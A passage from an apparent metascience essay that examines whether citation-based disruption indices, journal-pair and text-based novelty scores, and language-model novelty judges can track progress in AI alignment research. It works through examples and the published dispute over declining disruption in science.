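
Pasin and Sixt (2023), in *Dimensions*, describe this as an average. Each later paper scores 1 if it belongs to Ni, −1 if it belongs to Nj and 0 if it belongs to Nk. Papers in Nk pull the average towards zero because they cover a similar topic without citing the focal paper, which suggests it made little difference either way.

Suppose an alignment paper builds on two works, a forum post F and a preprint A. Ten later papers cite the alignment paper. Six of them also cite F, two also cite A, and two cite neither. Another eight papers cite only F, and four cite only A. Then Ni is 2, Nj is 8, Nk is 12, and D = (2 − 8)/22 = −0.27, so the paper looks like an extension of earlier work.

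If the database has no record of F, the six papers that cite both the focal paper and F appear to cite only the focal paper, and the eight that cite only F are not counted. If A is missing too, every paper that cites the focal paper appears to cite none of the earlier work.

| Works in the database | Ni | Nj | Nk | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and A | 2 | 8 | 12 | −0.27 |
| A only | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.43 |
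| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The same paper can therefore score as mildly consolidating or as disruptive as the index allows, depending on whether a database covers forum posts and preprints. Missing later works can instead lower the score. If the database includes F and A but omits the eight works that cite only F because they are forum posts, Nk falls to 4 and D falls to −6/14, or −0.43.

### Variants

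The most widely used version, CD5, counts only papers published within five years after the focal paper, so that old and new papers have equal time to collect citations. The window can greatly change a score. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96 when analysts count all later papers, but Pasin and Sixt list five-year scores of 0.52 to 0.63, depending on the database.

Another version leaves Nk out of the denominator because Nk is often much larger than the other two numbers and pushes most scores close to zero. Under this version, the alignment paper would score (2 − 8)/10, or −0.6, with full data. Omitting F would change the score to 0.6, so this version is no more reliable when references are missing.

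A version usually written DI5 counts a later paper in Nj only if it cites the focal paper and at least five of the focal paper's references, because one shared reference may mean very little. (The 5 is a number of references, not years as in CD5.) DI5 works badly for papers with short reference lists. The alignment paper has only two references, and no later paper cites both F and A, so even a threshold of two would leave Nj at zero. Its score would become 2/14, or 0.14.

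Some analysts multiply D by the number of citations, so that a paper with three citations can't count as a major breakthrough. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) objects that this magnifies tiny differences in D. For example, a paper with a D of 0.01 and 3,000 citations would score 30, ahead of a paper with a D of 0.5 and 50 citations, which would score 25. Analysts can instead keep the two numbers separate and set a minimum for each, but it isn't obvious what the minimums should be.

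*Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025) converts each score to a percentile among papers from the same year, which makes papers easier to compare. But if analysts rank alignment papers only against each other, the percentiles hide any change in the field's average, as field normalisation does.

The choice of index version can reverse a study's conclusion. Wu, Wang and Evans found that small teams produce more disruptive papers. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, used a five-year citation window, controlled for the number of references, and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and its Most Cited Reference*, report that both results are reproducible and that the effect changes direction when the window reaches about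 ten years. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* addresses this kind of problem by running the same analysis under many defensible versions of the index to see which conclusions hold.

### The reported decline in disruption

In 2023 Funk, Michael Park and Erin Leahey reported in *Nature* that science and technology were becoming much less disruptive. The average score they measured fell by around 90% between 1945 and 2010, according to *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026). Popular Science's *‘Disruptive’ science is slowing* reports that the average fell from 0.51 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.21 to almost nothing in medicine. The number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same, but they became a smaller share of a rapidly growing literature.

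On 12 August 2026 *Nature* published a critique by Vincent Holst and colleagues, together with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. Both groups had already detailed their arguments in preprints.

The critique, *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024), concerns database records that list no references. No later paper can share a reference with such a record, so Nj and Nk are both zero, and a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. The alignment paper scored 1 for the same reason once F and A were both missing.

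Holst and colleagues noticed that a fault in plotting software had caused a chart in the 2023 study to omit 972,161 papers with a score of 1, although the study's calculations included them. In SciSciNet, a free database, 97% of the papers with this score had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up a random sample of 100 papers with no recorded references and found that 93 did have references, as did 98 of 100 patents.

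Records with no references score 1, so the average disruption score can fall simply because such records become rarer. Suppose papers with references average 0.01 in every year. If 20% of the records from 1950 have no references, the overall average for that year is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.21. If the share is 2% in 2010, the average is about 0.03. Disruption appears to have fallen by 86% only because the later records are more complete.

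Holst and colleagues ran three tests of whether this had happened:

1. They removed the records with a score of 1, or those with no references. The decline in papers almost disappeared, and the decline in patents shrank.
2. They added a term for zero references to the 2023 study's statistical model. The share of the variation in papers' scores that the model explained rose from 15% to 95%, and the decline in papers again seemed to vanish.
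3. They shuffled the citations at random, keeping each paper's date and its numbers of references and citations. The shuffled network showed almost the same decline as the real one, even though its citations no longer carried any information about ideas.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, using the critics' own methods. In SciSciNet's ready-made scores, which exclude papers without references, the average paper fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. When they applied the critics' statistical model to their original data, papers' scores still fell by 0.082, and patents' scores fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010. The fall for papers is nearly as large as the gap between an average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning one (0.131).

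Park and colleagues also argue that the shuffling test is misleading because shuffling largely preserves Nk, so any trend that comes from Nk appears in both the real and shuffled networks. When they left Nk out of the index, the real network still showed a decline, but the shuffled one showed no trend. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because hardly any later paper in a shuffled network cites both the focal paper and one of its references. Nearly every paper therefore scores close to 1, and the average can barely change.

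Park and colleagues' strongest objection concerns the critics' data, which came from SciSciNet. Papers with a score of 1 make up 23.1% of the records there, but 4.3% of those that Park and colleagues took from Web of Science. Of the 100 papers the critics looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of these had their references properly recorded there. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, adds that one in five works in the critics' data is not research. Such works, including editorials, obituaries and children's books, often cite nothing, and the 2023 study excluded them.

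The two groups agree on some points. Park and colleagues accept that the chart was faulty, and nobody disputes that a record with no references and at least one citation automatically scores 1. In a statement from their university, VUB, the critics say that "almost the entire decline" disappears after correction, but that this is no evidence that science is becoming more disruptive. The published critique has a more cautious title than the preprint, and says that errors in the data "can partially drive" the decline.

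Researchers still disagree about how to treat records with no references. Current studies such as *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) leave these records out. Park and colleagues object to excluding them all, because some founding patents in biotechnology really did cite no earlier patents.

The data do seem to show a decline, but a smaller one than the 2023 study reported. Park and colleagues emphasise that their results are statistically significant, but with more than 22 million papers even a trivial trend would be, so the size of the fall matters more. The corrected fall of 0.082 is less than half the fall originally reported for medicine and about a sixth of that for the social sciences. The comparison is rough, because the corrected figure covers all fields and adjusts for changes in citation practices. The fall of 15.5 percentile points sounds larger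 than it is, because most papers score so close to zero that a tiny change in D can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

Others can't easily settle the dispute because Web of Science does not allow its data to be shared. Holst and colleagues say they reconstructed the data behind the 2023 study, but Funk told The Economist that they did it improperly (*Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*). Curry and Waltman point out that third parties could have checked if the data had been open.

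### What missing references would do to an alignment trend

Leaving out papers with no recorded references would not solve the problem for alignment research. In the worked example, it would remove the paper if both F and A were missing. If only F were missing, the paper would remain, with one recorded reference and a score of 0.43 instead of −0.27.

Errors of this kind could easily create a false decline in alignment research's disruption scores. Suppose every alignment paper resembles the one in the example, and the database always includes A. If it includes F for 20% of early papers and 80% of later ones, the average score falls from 0.29 to −0.13. This could happen simply because researchers started publishing similar work on preprint servers and at conferences instead of posting it on forums.

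A stricter rule, requiring a longer reference list, lowers the average considerably. Pasin and Sixt calculated a mean score of 0.17 for 79 million publications of all kinds and 0.00 for journal articles with at least ten references. But the rule also removes real breakthroughs such as Watson and Crick's paper, which has too few references to get a score. A minimum of ten would exclude some short alignment papers too, and it would still admit a paper with ten indexed references and five missing ones.

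A database's start date can have a similar effect. *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023) attributes part of the reported decline in patents' disruptiveness to truncation bias. References to anything older than the data are missing, so the earliest patents look more disruptive than they were. After extending the data to 2016 and allowing for a change in US patent law, the paper found that the number of highly disruptive patents had risen since 1980, particularly in information technology. An alignment dataset that began in 2018, when the Alignment Forum opened, would also be missing references to earlier work.

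Park, Leahey and Funk have since helped to compile an inventory of research on the question. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which found a decline. Many use similar formulas and overlapping databases, so their results are not all independent. The studies that don't use citations are more persuasive in this respect. One compared the features of car models, and another analysed images of Japanese woodblock prints. But these studies measure whether products or pictures resemble earlier ones, and a decline in the originality of cars is weak evidence that science has become less disruptive.

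The inventory also includes two studies of AI. One found that AI research became more disruptive after 2014, and the other found that AI patents had become less disruptive over the past two decades. Both could be true, since researchers and companies may be doing different things. But someone using these results to judge whether AI was advancing in those years would have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

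### Longer reference lists

Petersen and colleagues argue that disruption scores would fall even if every database were complete, because authors cite more works than they used to. In their data, the average paper had 9 references in the 1960s and 23 in the 2000s. They call the growth in the total number of citations "citation inflation", by analogy with rising prices. Their argument starts by rewriting the index:

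D = D′ / (1 + R), where D′ = (Ni − Nj)/(Ni + Nj) and R = Nk/(Ni + Nj)

D′ is the version of D without Nk, and it always lies between −1 and 1. R is the ratio of the number of papers that cite only the references to the number that cite the focal paper, and it has no upper limit. As R grows, D gets closer to zero, whatever the value of D′.

In the alignment example with full data, D′ is −0.6 and R is 12/10, or 1.2, so D is −0.6/2.2 = −0.27, as before. Suppose reference lists get longer, and three times as many papers cite F or A without citing the focal paper. R rises to 3.6 and D becomes −0.13. The focal paper now seems less consolidating, although the papers that cite it have not changed. A disruptive paper's positive score would also fall towards zero.

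Hiring more researchers should not change D on its own. If twice as many papers appear each year, Ni, Nj and Nk should all roughly double. This is an advantage over citation counts, which rise when a field grows. Longer reference lists, however, increase Nk relative to Ni and Nj. A five-year window doesn't correct this, because it reduces all three in similar proportions.

Petersen and colleagues tested the argument on artificial citation networks and on real papers. In the artificial networks, where they could set the length of reference lists, the distribution of scores was stable without citation inflation. Among 3 million real papers from 1990 to 2009, going from 5 references to 50 lowered a paper's expected score by about 0.06, with its number of authors, citations and year of publication held constant. That is close to the fall of 0.082 that Park and colleagues found after correcting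 for missing references. But Park and colleagues' model also adjusts for reference lists, so citation inflation cannot simply account for the whole fall.

Self-citation adds to the problem because an author who follows up a paper often cites both it and the earlier work behind it, which increases Nj and lowers D. Small research groups that publish long series of related papers may therefore look more consolidating than they are.

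The Economist reports that Petersen's team reanalysed the data in 2025 and found that disruption may even have increased between 2005 and 2015. Wu and colleagues reply that the steepest decline came before 1990, and that the analysis may have missed some of the most disruptive papers because it excluded those with fewer than ten references.

In alignment, the average reference list has probably grown as researchers have moved from forum posts to conference papers, which have long related-work sections. This would push D towards zero whether or not the field was making progress.

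### Iraq and Nigeria

Larrègue and Gingras doubt that better data would fix the index, because they don't think it measures innovation. They examined a 2026 article in *Science* that compared countries by the share of their papers with a positive score. The article discussed China, India, the United States and the United Kingdom, but did not label the countries at the top. Using the article's data, Larrègue and Gingras found that these were Iraq, where 57.5% of papers had a positive score, and Nigeria, with 56%. India ranked 26th, with 34.3%, and China 66th, with 26.9%.

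The article attributed the differences between countries to age, arguing that younger scientists are more disruptive. But researchers in Iraq, Nigeria and China have all had careers averaging between 5.2 and 5.5 years, so age can't explain why Iraq's share is twice China's.

Larrègue and Gingras consider three explanations. The first, which they assume nobody believes, is that Iraqi and Nigerian scientists are making breakthroughs at an extraordinary rate. The second is that the index reflects complicated citation habits that have little to do with a paper's content. The third is that later authors are replacing internationally known references with local ones that better suit regional concerns. The ten countries with the highest shares averaged 1,836 publications, and the ten with the lowest averaged 27,196, so a high share seems to be partly a feature of small research systems.

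Missing references could also contribute. If a database covers Iraqi journals poorly, Iraqi papers will lose more of their references than Chinese ones. Alignment research resembles a small national research system in that its authors often cite work that people outside the field don't know, and much of that work is missing from the databases.

The ranking is a better argument against counting positive scores than against the index as a whole. A paper can score above zero with only a few citations. In an example from Larrègue and Gingras, a paper has three relevant later papers, two of which cite it alone, and scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. Analysts could avoid such cases by considering only papers with many citations, but the more basic objection would remain that people can change what they cite without changing what they think. Funk himself has some sympathy with this view. He says citation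 data are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure", a remark reported by the science writer Nicola Jones and quoted from her by Curry (2026) in *Meta Morsels 3*.

### Displacing the most-cited reference

Lin and colleagues defend the index by interpreting it more narrowly. They argue that it measures how much a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles.

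They begin with the same rewritten formula as Petersen and colleagues. R depends mostly on how many citations a paper's references have compared with the paper itself. A few references usually have most of those citations. In a sample of 1,000 papers, the most-cited reference had about 40% of the total. To get a high score, a paper therefore has to be cited by later papers instead of one famous predecessor.

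This explains why most scores are close to zero. The typical paper's most-cited reference has 119 times as many citations as the paper does, and only about 1% of papers are cited more than their most-cited reference. Lin and colleagues treat this as a sign that few papers redefine their field. But a paper's score also depends on which famous work it happens to cite. An alignment paper that cites a very popular paper on language models in its introduction will probably score close to zero, even if it makes a rival alignment method obsolete.

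In some of their examples, the newer paper clearly replaced a wrong answer. Watson and Crick's most-cited reference was Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's proposal that DNA has three strands. Other examples are less convincing. Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers outscored its most-cited reference, Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper on incompleteness, but Gödel's theorems remain true and Turing built on them. The paper reporting the 1995 discovery of a planet orbiting a Sun-like star overtook an earlier survey of double stars, which addressed a different question.

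Lin and colleagues also tested the idea on 49,077 highly cited papers with scores above 0.2. These papers shared a research field with their most-cited reference 52% of the time, compared with 1.4% if fields were matched at random. But researchers mostly cite work in their own field, whether or not they displace it. A better test would compare these papers with equally cited papers that had low scores.

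*Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) shows how easily authors can change the score. The study compared the preprints and published versions of 3,382 papers and found that revisions tended to add references from other fields and lower the disruption score. The additions may have improved the papers, but the central ideas are unlikely to have become less original between drafts.

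### Would progress in alignment displace earlier work?

Some progress in alignment would displace earlier work. Richard Ngo expects the greatest advances to introduce new concepts, and a new concept might make a line of earlier papers irrelevant. Researchers would then cite the paper that introduced it and stop citing the earlier ones. A better method for finding hidden flaws might displace a worse one in the same way.

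Historians and metascientists disagree about how often breakthroughs displace earlier ideas. Li and colleagues interviewed scientists about ten landmark breakthroughs and concluded that each one had displaced a dominant idea. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026), an essay, cites a survey that found virtually all of 761 major breakthroughs had developed cumulatively. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because a paper can refute one predecessor while relying on many others, and the disruption index has to combine both relationships in a single score.

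Much of the progress that alignment researchers hope for is cumulative. If a system has ten independent flaws and a new method fixes the sixth, developers still need the methods that fixed the first five. Later papers will tend to cite these methods together, so the average disruption score could stay negative throughout, even if the work produced a safe system.

The index can also give a refutation the wrong sign. Suppose a paper exposes a flaw in a popular test for flattery. Researchers who accept this will probably cite the test and the refutation together, to explain why they have stopped using the test. Each paper that cites both adds one to Nj, so the refutation appears to consolidate the work it discredited. The refutation's score will rise only if people later stop citing the test.

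Researchers can also abandon a topic without solving it. If AI companies adopt a new way of training models, alignment researchers will study that method and cite the first papers about it, and they will cite papers on the old method less. In the essay, a new direction that merely changes the subject counts as fragmentation, not progress. A field that switched fashionable methods every two years could have a high disruption score without getting any closer to aligning AI systems.

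Scientists also absorb some ideas so completely that they stop citing the source, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". If researchers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback cite only a recent version of the method, that version may seem to have displaced the original even though it depends on the original.

A rise in the average disruption score of alignment papers is therefore weak evidence of progress, since a change of fashion or a gap in the database could just as easily cause the same rise. The index may be more useful for choosing individual papers to examine. If a paper has many citations, a high score and a complete set of references, its readers have probably stopped citing something they used to cite. An expert could then read the paper and its most-cited reference, and judge whether the newer work answers the same question better.

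## Novelty scores

Novelty scores usually rest on the idea that new knowledge comes from combining old knowledge in unfamiliar ways. Analysts therefore look for journals, words or concepts that rarely appear together. Unlike disruption indices, most novelty scores do not depend on later citations.

### Unusual pairs of journals

Brian Uzzi and colleagues introduced the best-known score in 2013. The analyst lists every pair of works in a paper's references and notes which journals they come from. A paper with 20 references has 190 pairs. The analyst counts how often each pair of journals appears together across all reference lists, then shuffles the citation graph many times to see how often the pair would appear by chance:

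z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

Suppose two journals appear together 40 times, but average 100 times in the shuffled graphs, with a standard deviation of 15. Then z = (40 − 100)/15 = −4, which makes the pairing unusual. A paper's score is usually the 10th-percentile z-value among its journal pairs, so it reflects the paper's more unusual combinations.

The z-score depends on the size of the database, which is a drawback when tracking a field over time. If the literature grows fourfold and citing habits stay the same, the two journals appear together 160 times, against an expected 400. The standard deviation only roughly doubles, to 30, so z falls to −8 and the pairing looks twice as unusual as before.

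Lee, Walsh and Wang fixed this in 2015 by dividing instead of subtracting. *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?* (Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues, 2019) calls this score U. U is the negative natural logarithm of the ratio of observed to expected pairings at the paper's 10th percentile. In the example, the ratio is 0.4 before and after the literature grows, so U stays at 0.92.

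### First-time pairs

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) count only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and give more weight to distant pairs. To measure distance, they compare which other journals each of the two has appeared with. The cosine similarity of these two profiles is 1 if they match and 0 if they have nothing in common. The score adds up the distances over all new pairs:

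W = Σ (1 − cosine similarity)

A paper with two new pairs, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.2, scores 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. A new pair counts only if another paper repeats it within three years, so unlike most novelty scores, W isn't available on the day of publication. Because W is a sum, it also tends to rise as reference lists get longer.

### New words and distant concepts

Text-based scores use a paper's words instead of its references. The simplest is the share of a paper's keywords that are new to the subject. Others use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. These scores can measure how far a paper is from the most similar earlier paper.

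*Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between concepts, using the subject terms that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to biomedical papers. It combines three distances for each pair of terms, based on how often papers use both, how similar their meanings are, and how far apart they are in the library's classification. The most distant 10% of pairs count as novel, and a paper's score is the share of its pairs that are novel. A paper with three terms has three pairs, so one novel pair gives it a score of 0.33.

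### What happens with alignment papers

Journal-pair scores work badly when references have no informative venue. An alignment paper might cite 12 arXiv preprints, 4 forum posts and 4 papers from named conferences or journals. The database probably omits the posts, which leaves 16 references and 120 pairs. If the analyst treats arXiv as a journal, 66 of those pairs match arXiv with itself. Because arXiv covers subjects from astrophysics to economics, a reference list that combines two distant fields can look ordinary.

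If the analyst drops arXiv instead, only 6 pairs remain. Each of the four remaining references is in three of those pairs, so one odd reference can determine the score. The paper's score could also change when the database replaces the label "arXiv" with the conference where a preprint later appeared. Conference names are not very informative either, because the big machine learning conferences cover almost every branch of the field.

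Text-based scores avoid the venue problem because they need only an abstract, and an analyst could add forum posts to the comparison. Without those posts, however, the scores err in the opposite direction by overstating novelty. A paper that restates an old forum argument in academic language will look original because the database has no record of the argument. Zhao and colleagues' score would also be hard to apply to alignment, which has no equivalent of the medical library's subject terms.

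A keyword score cannot distinguish a new idea from a new name for an old one. If a paper has five familiar keywords and its author replaces one of them, "reward hacking", with a phrase nobody has used, the share of new keywords rises from 0 to 20%. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, warn that embeddings can also miss reworded ideas. They cite an evaluation that found the novelty check in AI Scientist, an automated research system, had passed micro-batching, a well-established training technique, as new.

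### Checking the scores against expert tags

Bornmann and colleagues tested U, W and a keyword score on 23,206 biomedical papers from 2013–2015. Experts had recommended all the papers on the website F1000Prime and tagged many of them to explain why. If a score measures novelty, papers with high scores should have more tags such as "new finding" and fewer such as "confirmation". The table gives the change in the expected number of tags when a score rises by one standard deviation.

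| Tag | U | W | Keyword score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New finding | +7.5% | −3.9% | −6.6% |
| Hypothesis | +17.7% | +1.6% | −1.3% |
| Novel drug target | +58.8% | −4.1% | −12.2% |
| Technical advance | +28.8% | −0.1% | −7.8% |
| Confirmation | −13.5% | −0.7% | −3.4% |
| Negative or null results | −19.9% | −4.8% | −9.1% |
| Controversial | −10.4% | +2.4% | −0.9% |

U moves in the expected direction for all four novelty tags, while W and the keyword score mostly do not. But U explains very little about any single paper, since the models' pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much they explain, was below 3% for every tag. Papers that experts tagged as challenging established dogma had lower U scores, which is a problem for using U to find paradigm shifts.

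Bornmann and colleagues report a minimum of −152.86 for W, but W cannot be negative because each new pair adds between 0 and 1. A calculation error may have contributed to W's poor result.

Zhao and colleagues compared their text-based score with Uzzi's original journal-pair score, using tags from the same website under its new name. They matched 874 tagged papers from the journal *PLoS ONE* with untagged papers from the same issue and discipline. Their score agreed with the tags better than the journal-pair score, by which papers tagged "new finding" were less novel than untagged ones. But the differences were small. Tagged papers averaged 0.138 and untagged ones 0.135, a gap that was statistically significant only with a stricter threshold for novel pairs. They also repeated the matching five times and pooled the results, so each tagged paper appears five times in the analysis, which probably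 makes the results look more certain than they are.

A study of prizewinners provides some further support for novelty scores based on journal pairs. In *The Innovative Distinctiveness of Prizewinners and their Networks*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared winners of 2,460 scientific prizes with scientists who had similar publication and citation records. The winners' papers scored as more novel, and the gap began about five years before the prize. The effect is again small, and it may partly reflect what prize committees like.

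Like the peer-review studies of citation counts, all of this evidence compares papers or people from the same period, so it cannot show that a field's average score rises when its researchers become more original.

### Testing the scores without experts

Experts' ratings of novelty are hard to separate from their opinion of a paper's quality. In 2022 and 2023 the conference ICLR asked reviewers to rate novelty directly. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, took 200 papers on which the reviewers agreed strongly, half rated very high for technical novelty and half rated very low. In 93.5% of cases, a high-rated paper had been accepted or a low-rated one rejected. One language-model system, RAG-Novelty, correlated well with the ratings (0.69), but the correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone. The overall correlation barely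 changed when Liu and Zhai gave the system summaries of the wrong earlier papers, so the system was apparently judging how good the abstract sounded.

Liu and Zhai therefore tested ten systems on AI papers without using ratings. They changed the set of earlier work to which a system compared each paper, and checked whether the score moved as it should under three axioms:

1. Novelty should fall when the earlier work covers more of the paper's content.
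2. It should rise when the earlier work becomes less relevant to the paper.
3. It should fall when the comparison set comes from a later period, because more of the paper's ideas will have become familiar.

No system did well on all three tests. The strongest system scores a paper by its embedding distance from the nearest earlier paper. Its score fell every time Liu and Zhai added an exact copy of the paper to the earlier literature, and 99% of the time when they added a reworded copy. These results are more reassuring than Shahid and colleagues' warning. But when Liu and Zhai scattered reworded versions of a quarter of the paper's claims across several earlier papers, the score fell only 66% of the time. RAG-Novelty's score fell in only 28% of cases when they added an exact copy.

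The nearest-paper score did even worse on real disputes about novelty. Liu and Zhai found 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the comparison set lowered the score in only 25% of them, because in the rest some other paper was already closer. For the same reason, the score could easily miss an old idea that an alignment researcher revives in a new setting.

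The third axiom is the most troublesome for tracking a field. No system reliably scored a paper as less novel when comparing it with later work than with work from just before it. The nearest-paper score often rated the paper as more novel against later work, perhaps because vocabulary changes after a paper is published as well as before. A field could therefore seem inventive because its terminology was changing quickly.

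Growth in a field also distorts this score. If papers were scattered evenly at random over a flat map, having ten times as many would cut the average distance from a new paper to its nearest neighbour to about a third. A rapidly growing field would therefore appear to be running out of ideas even if its researchers were as original as ever. Comparing each paper with a fixed number of earlier ones would help.

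### Language models as judges

A language model can read a paper and judge its novelty directly. The largest test so far is the Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge, which the UK's Metascience Unit and its partners launched in September 2025. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project* (Anajama, 2026) reports that more than 41,000 experts rated 37,480 recent papers from all disciplines, and 30 teams tried to predict the ratings. LENS, a system built at the Jülich research centre in Germany, won.

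*Should OpenAlex publish a novelty score?* (Demes, 2026) describes how a language model can score a paper's novelty. The model reads the paper and some of the works it cites to reconstruct what people knew at the time and which questions were open. It then identifies what the paper adds, collects arguments for and against its novelty, and gives a score from 0 to 100 with a confidence interval and a written justification. In September 2026, OpenAlex was considering whether to publish such scores.

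Of the 30 entries, LENS came closest to the experts, but it may still not have matched them closely. The test covered only journal articles. Forum posts could be harder to assess because they often omit the references LENS would need to reconstruct earlier work.

Simpler language-model judges are unstable. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on ICLR 2026 submissions. One test paired papers whose originality reviewers had praised with papers whose originality reviewers had disputed. Another paired the praised papers with ideas written by a language model. Telling a judge that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. The same change of wording helped one model and hurt another. Giving the models related abstracts or more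 time to reason helped little.

All six models' training data ended before September 2025, so newer models may do better. Sternlicht and colleagues also did not test LENS, which uses much more text than an abstract and five related abstracts. But their finding about instability does not depend on whether the reviewers were right, because opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be correct.

Language models used as judges also tend to avoid calling research ideas "not novel", as Schopf and Färber (2026) found in *Is this Idea Novel?*. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on the same 1,381 ideas and found that their scores clustered heavily around the middle of the five-point scale. If scores bunch together like this, a real change in a field's originality will look smaller than it is.

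Some published results are weaker than they sound. In *NoveltyScope*, Tian and Liang (2026) had language models argue for and against a paper's novelty before one of them gave it a score from 1 to 5. Their best version missed the experts' score by 1.16 points on average. The test had 50 papers, ten at each score, so a program that always answered 3 would have missed by 1.2 on average.

Disagreement among experts limits how closely any judge of novelty can match their ratings. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between its own score and experts' average ratings, and argues that this is close to the practical limit because pairs of experts agree about equally weakly. That argument sets the limit too low. An average of several experts' ratings is less noisy than one expert's, so a good score should agree with the average better than two experts agree with each other.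 Experts can also agree more if they share a definition. Shahid and colleagues had two experts judge ideas only against a fixed set of papers, with novelty defined as a difference in purpose, method, evaluation or application. The experts' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.68.

Changes in how authors write could produce a false trend in the scores that language models give papers. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, studied 99,245 articles from the UK's research assessment. ChatGPT gave higher scores to abstracts that explicitly claimed novelty, and in 30 of 34 fields the gap was larger for originality than for significance or rigour. They acknowledge that papers making such claims may be more novel. But if ChatGPT is responding partly to the wording, a field's score could rise because its authors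 claimed novelty more often.

The other drift is in who writes the research. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that language models rated research questions written by other models as highly novel, and strongly preferred them to the questions that human authors had actually asked. Experts did not share this view. As AI systems write more alignment research, novelty scores from a language-model judge might rise sharply even if human readers would see no such rise in originality.

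An analyst could at least use the same model and prompt for every year. But Liu and Zhai point out that restricting what a model can look up does not remove what it learned in training. A model trained in 2026 has been trained on work that followed a 2018 paper, so it may rate the paper's ideas as obvious. Older papers would then get lower scores than they deserved, and the field would appear to have become more original.

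### Does alignment need novelty?

Even a perfect novelty score would measure only one part of good research. The UK's Metascience Unit wants to add indicators of rigour and impact to form a "basket" with novelty, according to Research Agenda's *The metascience unit sets out its thinking on AI-powered research evaluation* (2026).

Much of the work that matters for safety is not novel. Suppose a company relies on a published method for finding hidden flaws in its models, and another team shows that the method fails on newer models. The second paper could prevent a serious mistake, but it would use nearly the same references and vocabulary as the first. Bornmann and colleagues' results suggest that such a paper would get a low score, since null results had the lowest U scores of any tag relative to expectation. Careful engineering has the same problem. If a monitor checks a million outputs a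 day, reducing its false alarms from 1% to 0.01% cuts them from 10,000 to 100, which a few people could investigate. That might make the monitor usable, even if the improvement came entirely from better data and patient testing.

There is also a good case for valuing novelty in alignment. If the field still lacks the right concepts, as Ngo argues, replicating and refining today's methods might not address its main problem. Reviewers can be hostile to unfamiliar work. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators gave systematically lower marks to highly novel grant proposals. An early novelty score might help funders notice novel work, which often gains recognition late.

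This second argument shows that alignment may need some new ideas, but it doesn't show that a rise in average novelty is progress. In a field without a shared framework, each group can start from its own assumptions and invent its own terms, so the field can produce new ideas indefinitely. Its novelty scores would stay high even if it made no progress. If one of those ideas turned out to be right, other researchers would adopt its vocabulary, cite the same founding papers and work through its consequences, and the field's average novelty would probably fall.

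## Testing the measures against recognised breakthroughs

Metascientists usually test disruption indices on papers that prize committees, journal editors or surveyed experts have identified as breakthroughs. They check whether the index ranks these papers above ordinary ones. If an index ranks Nobel-winning papers no higher than other papers in the same journals, it is probably not measuring breakthroughs.

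Researchers often summarise the result as the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots the share of breakthroughs that an index catches against the share of ordinary papers it wrongly flags, as the cut-off moves. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen breakthrough scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect index gives 1. The AUC is also the average share of ordinary papers that a breakthrough outranks, so even with an AUC of 0.83, a breakthrough would have an average of 1,700 out of 10,000 ordinary papers above it.

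### Nobel-winning papers

Wu, Wang and Evans ran the best-known test in 2019. According to Leibel and Bornmann, they compared 877 Nobel-winning papers from 1902–2009 with about 3.4 million papers from the same journals and years. The Nobel papers had a mean disruption score of 0.10, which was in the top 2%.

In *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025), Evans repeated the test with a colleague and found a weaker result. They used 309 Nobel papers from 1945–2009 and counted only citations from each paper's first five years. The mean score was 0.02, near the top 7%, but the median was −0.006, so most Nobel papers scored as consolidating.

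The mean score of a group of papers can rank high even when most of the papers do not. If nine papers score −0.006 and one scores 0.26, their mean is about 0.02. Most papers in the literature score so close to zero that 0.02 ranks high, but only one of the ten papers reached it.

Other tests also conflict. Leibel and Bornmann review three, by Wei and colleagues (2020), Wei and colleagues (2023) and Wang and colleagues (2023). Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) report a further test in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*.

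| Test | Prize papers | Compared with | Result for the disruption index |
|---|---|---|---|
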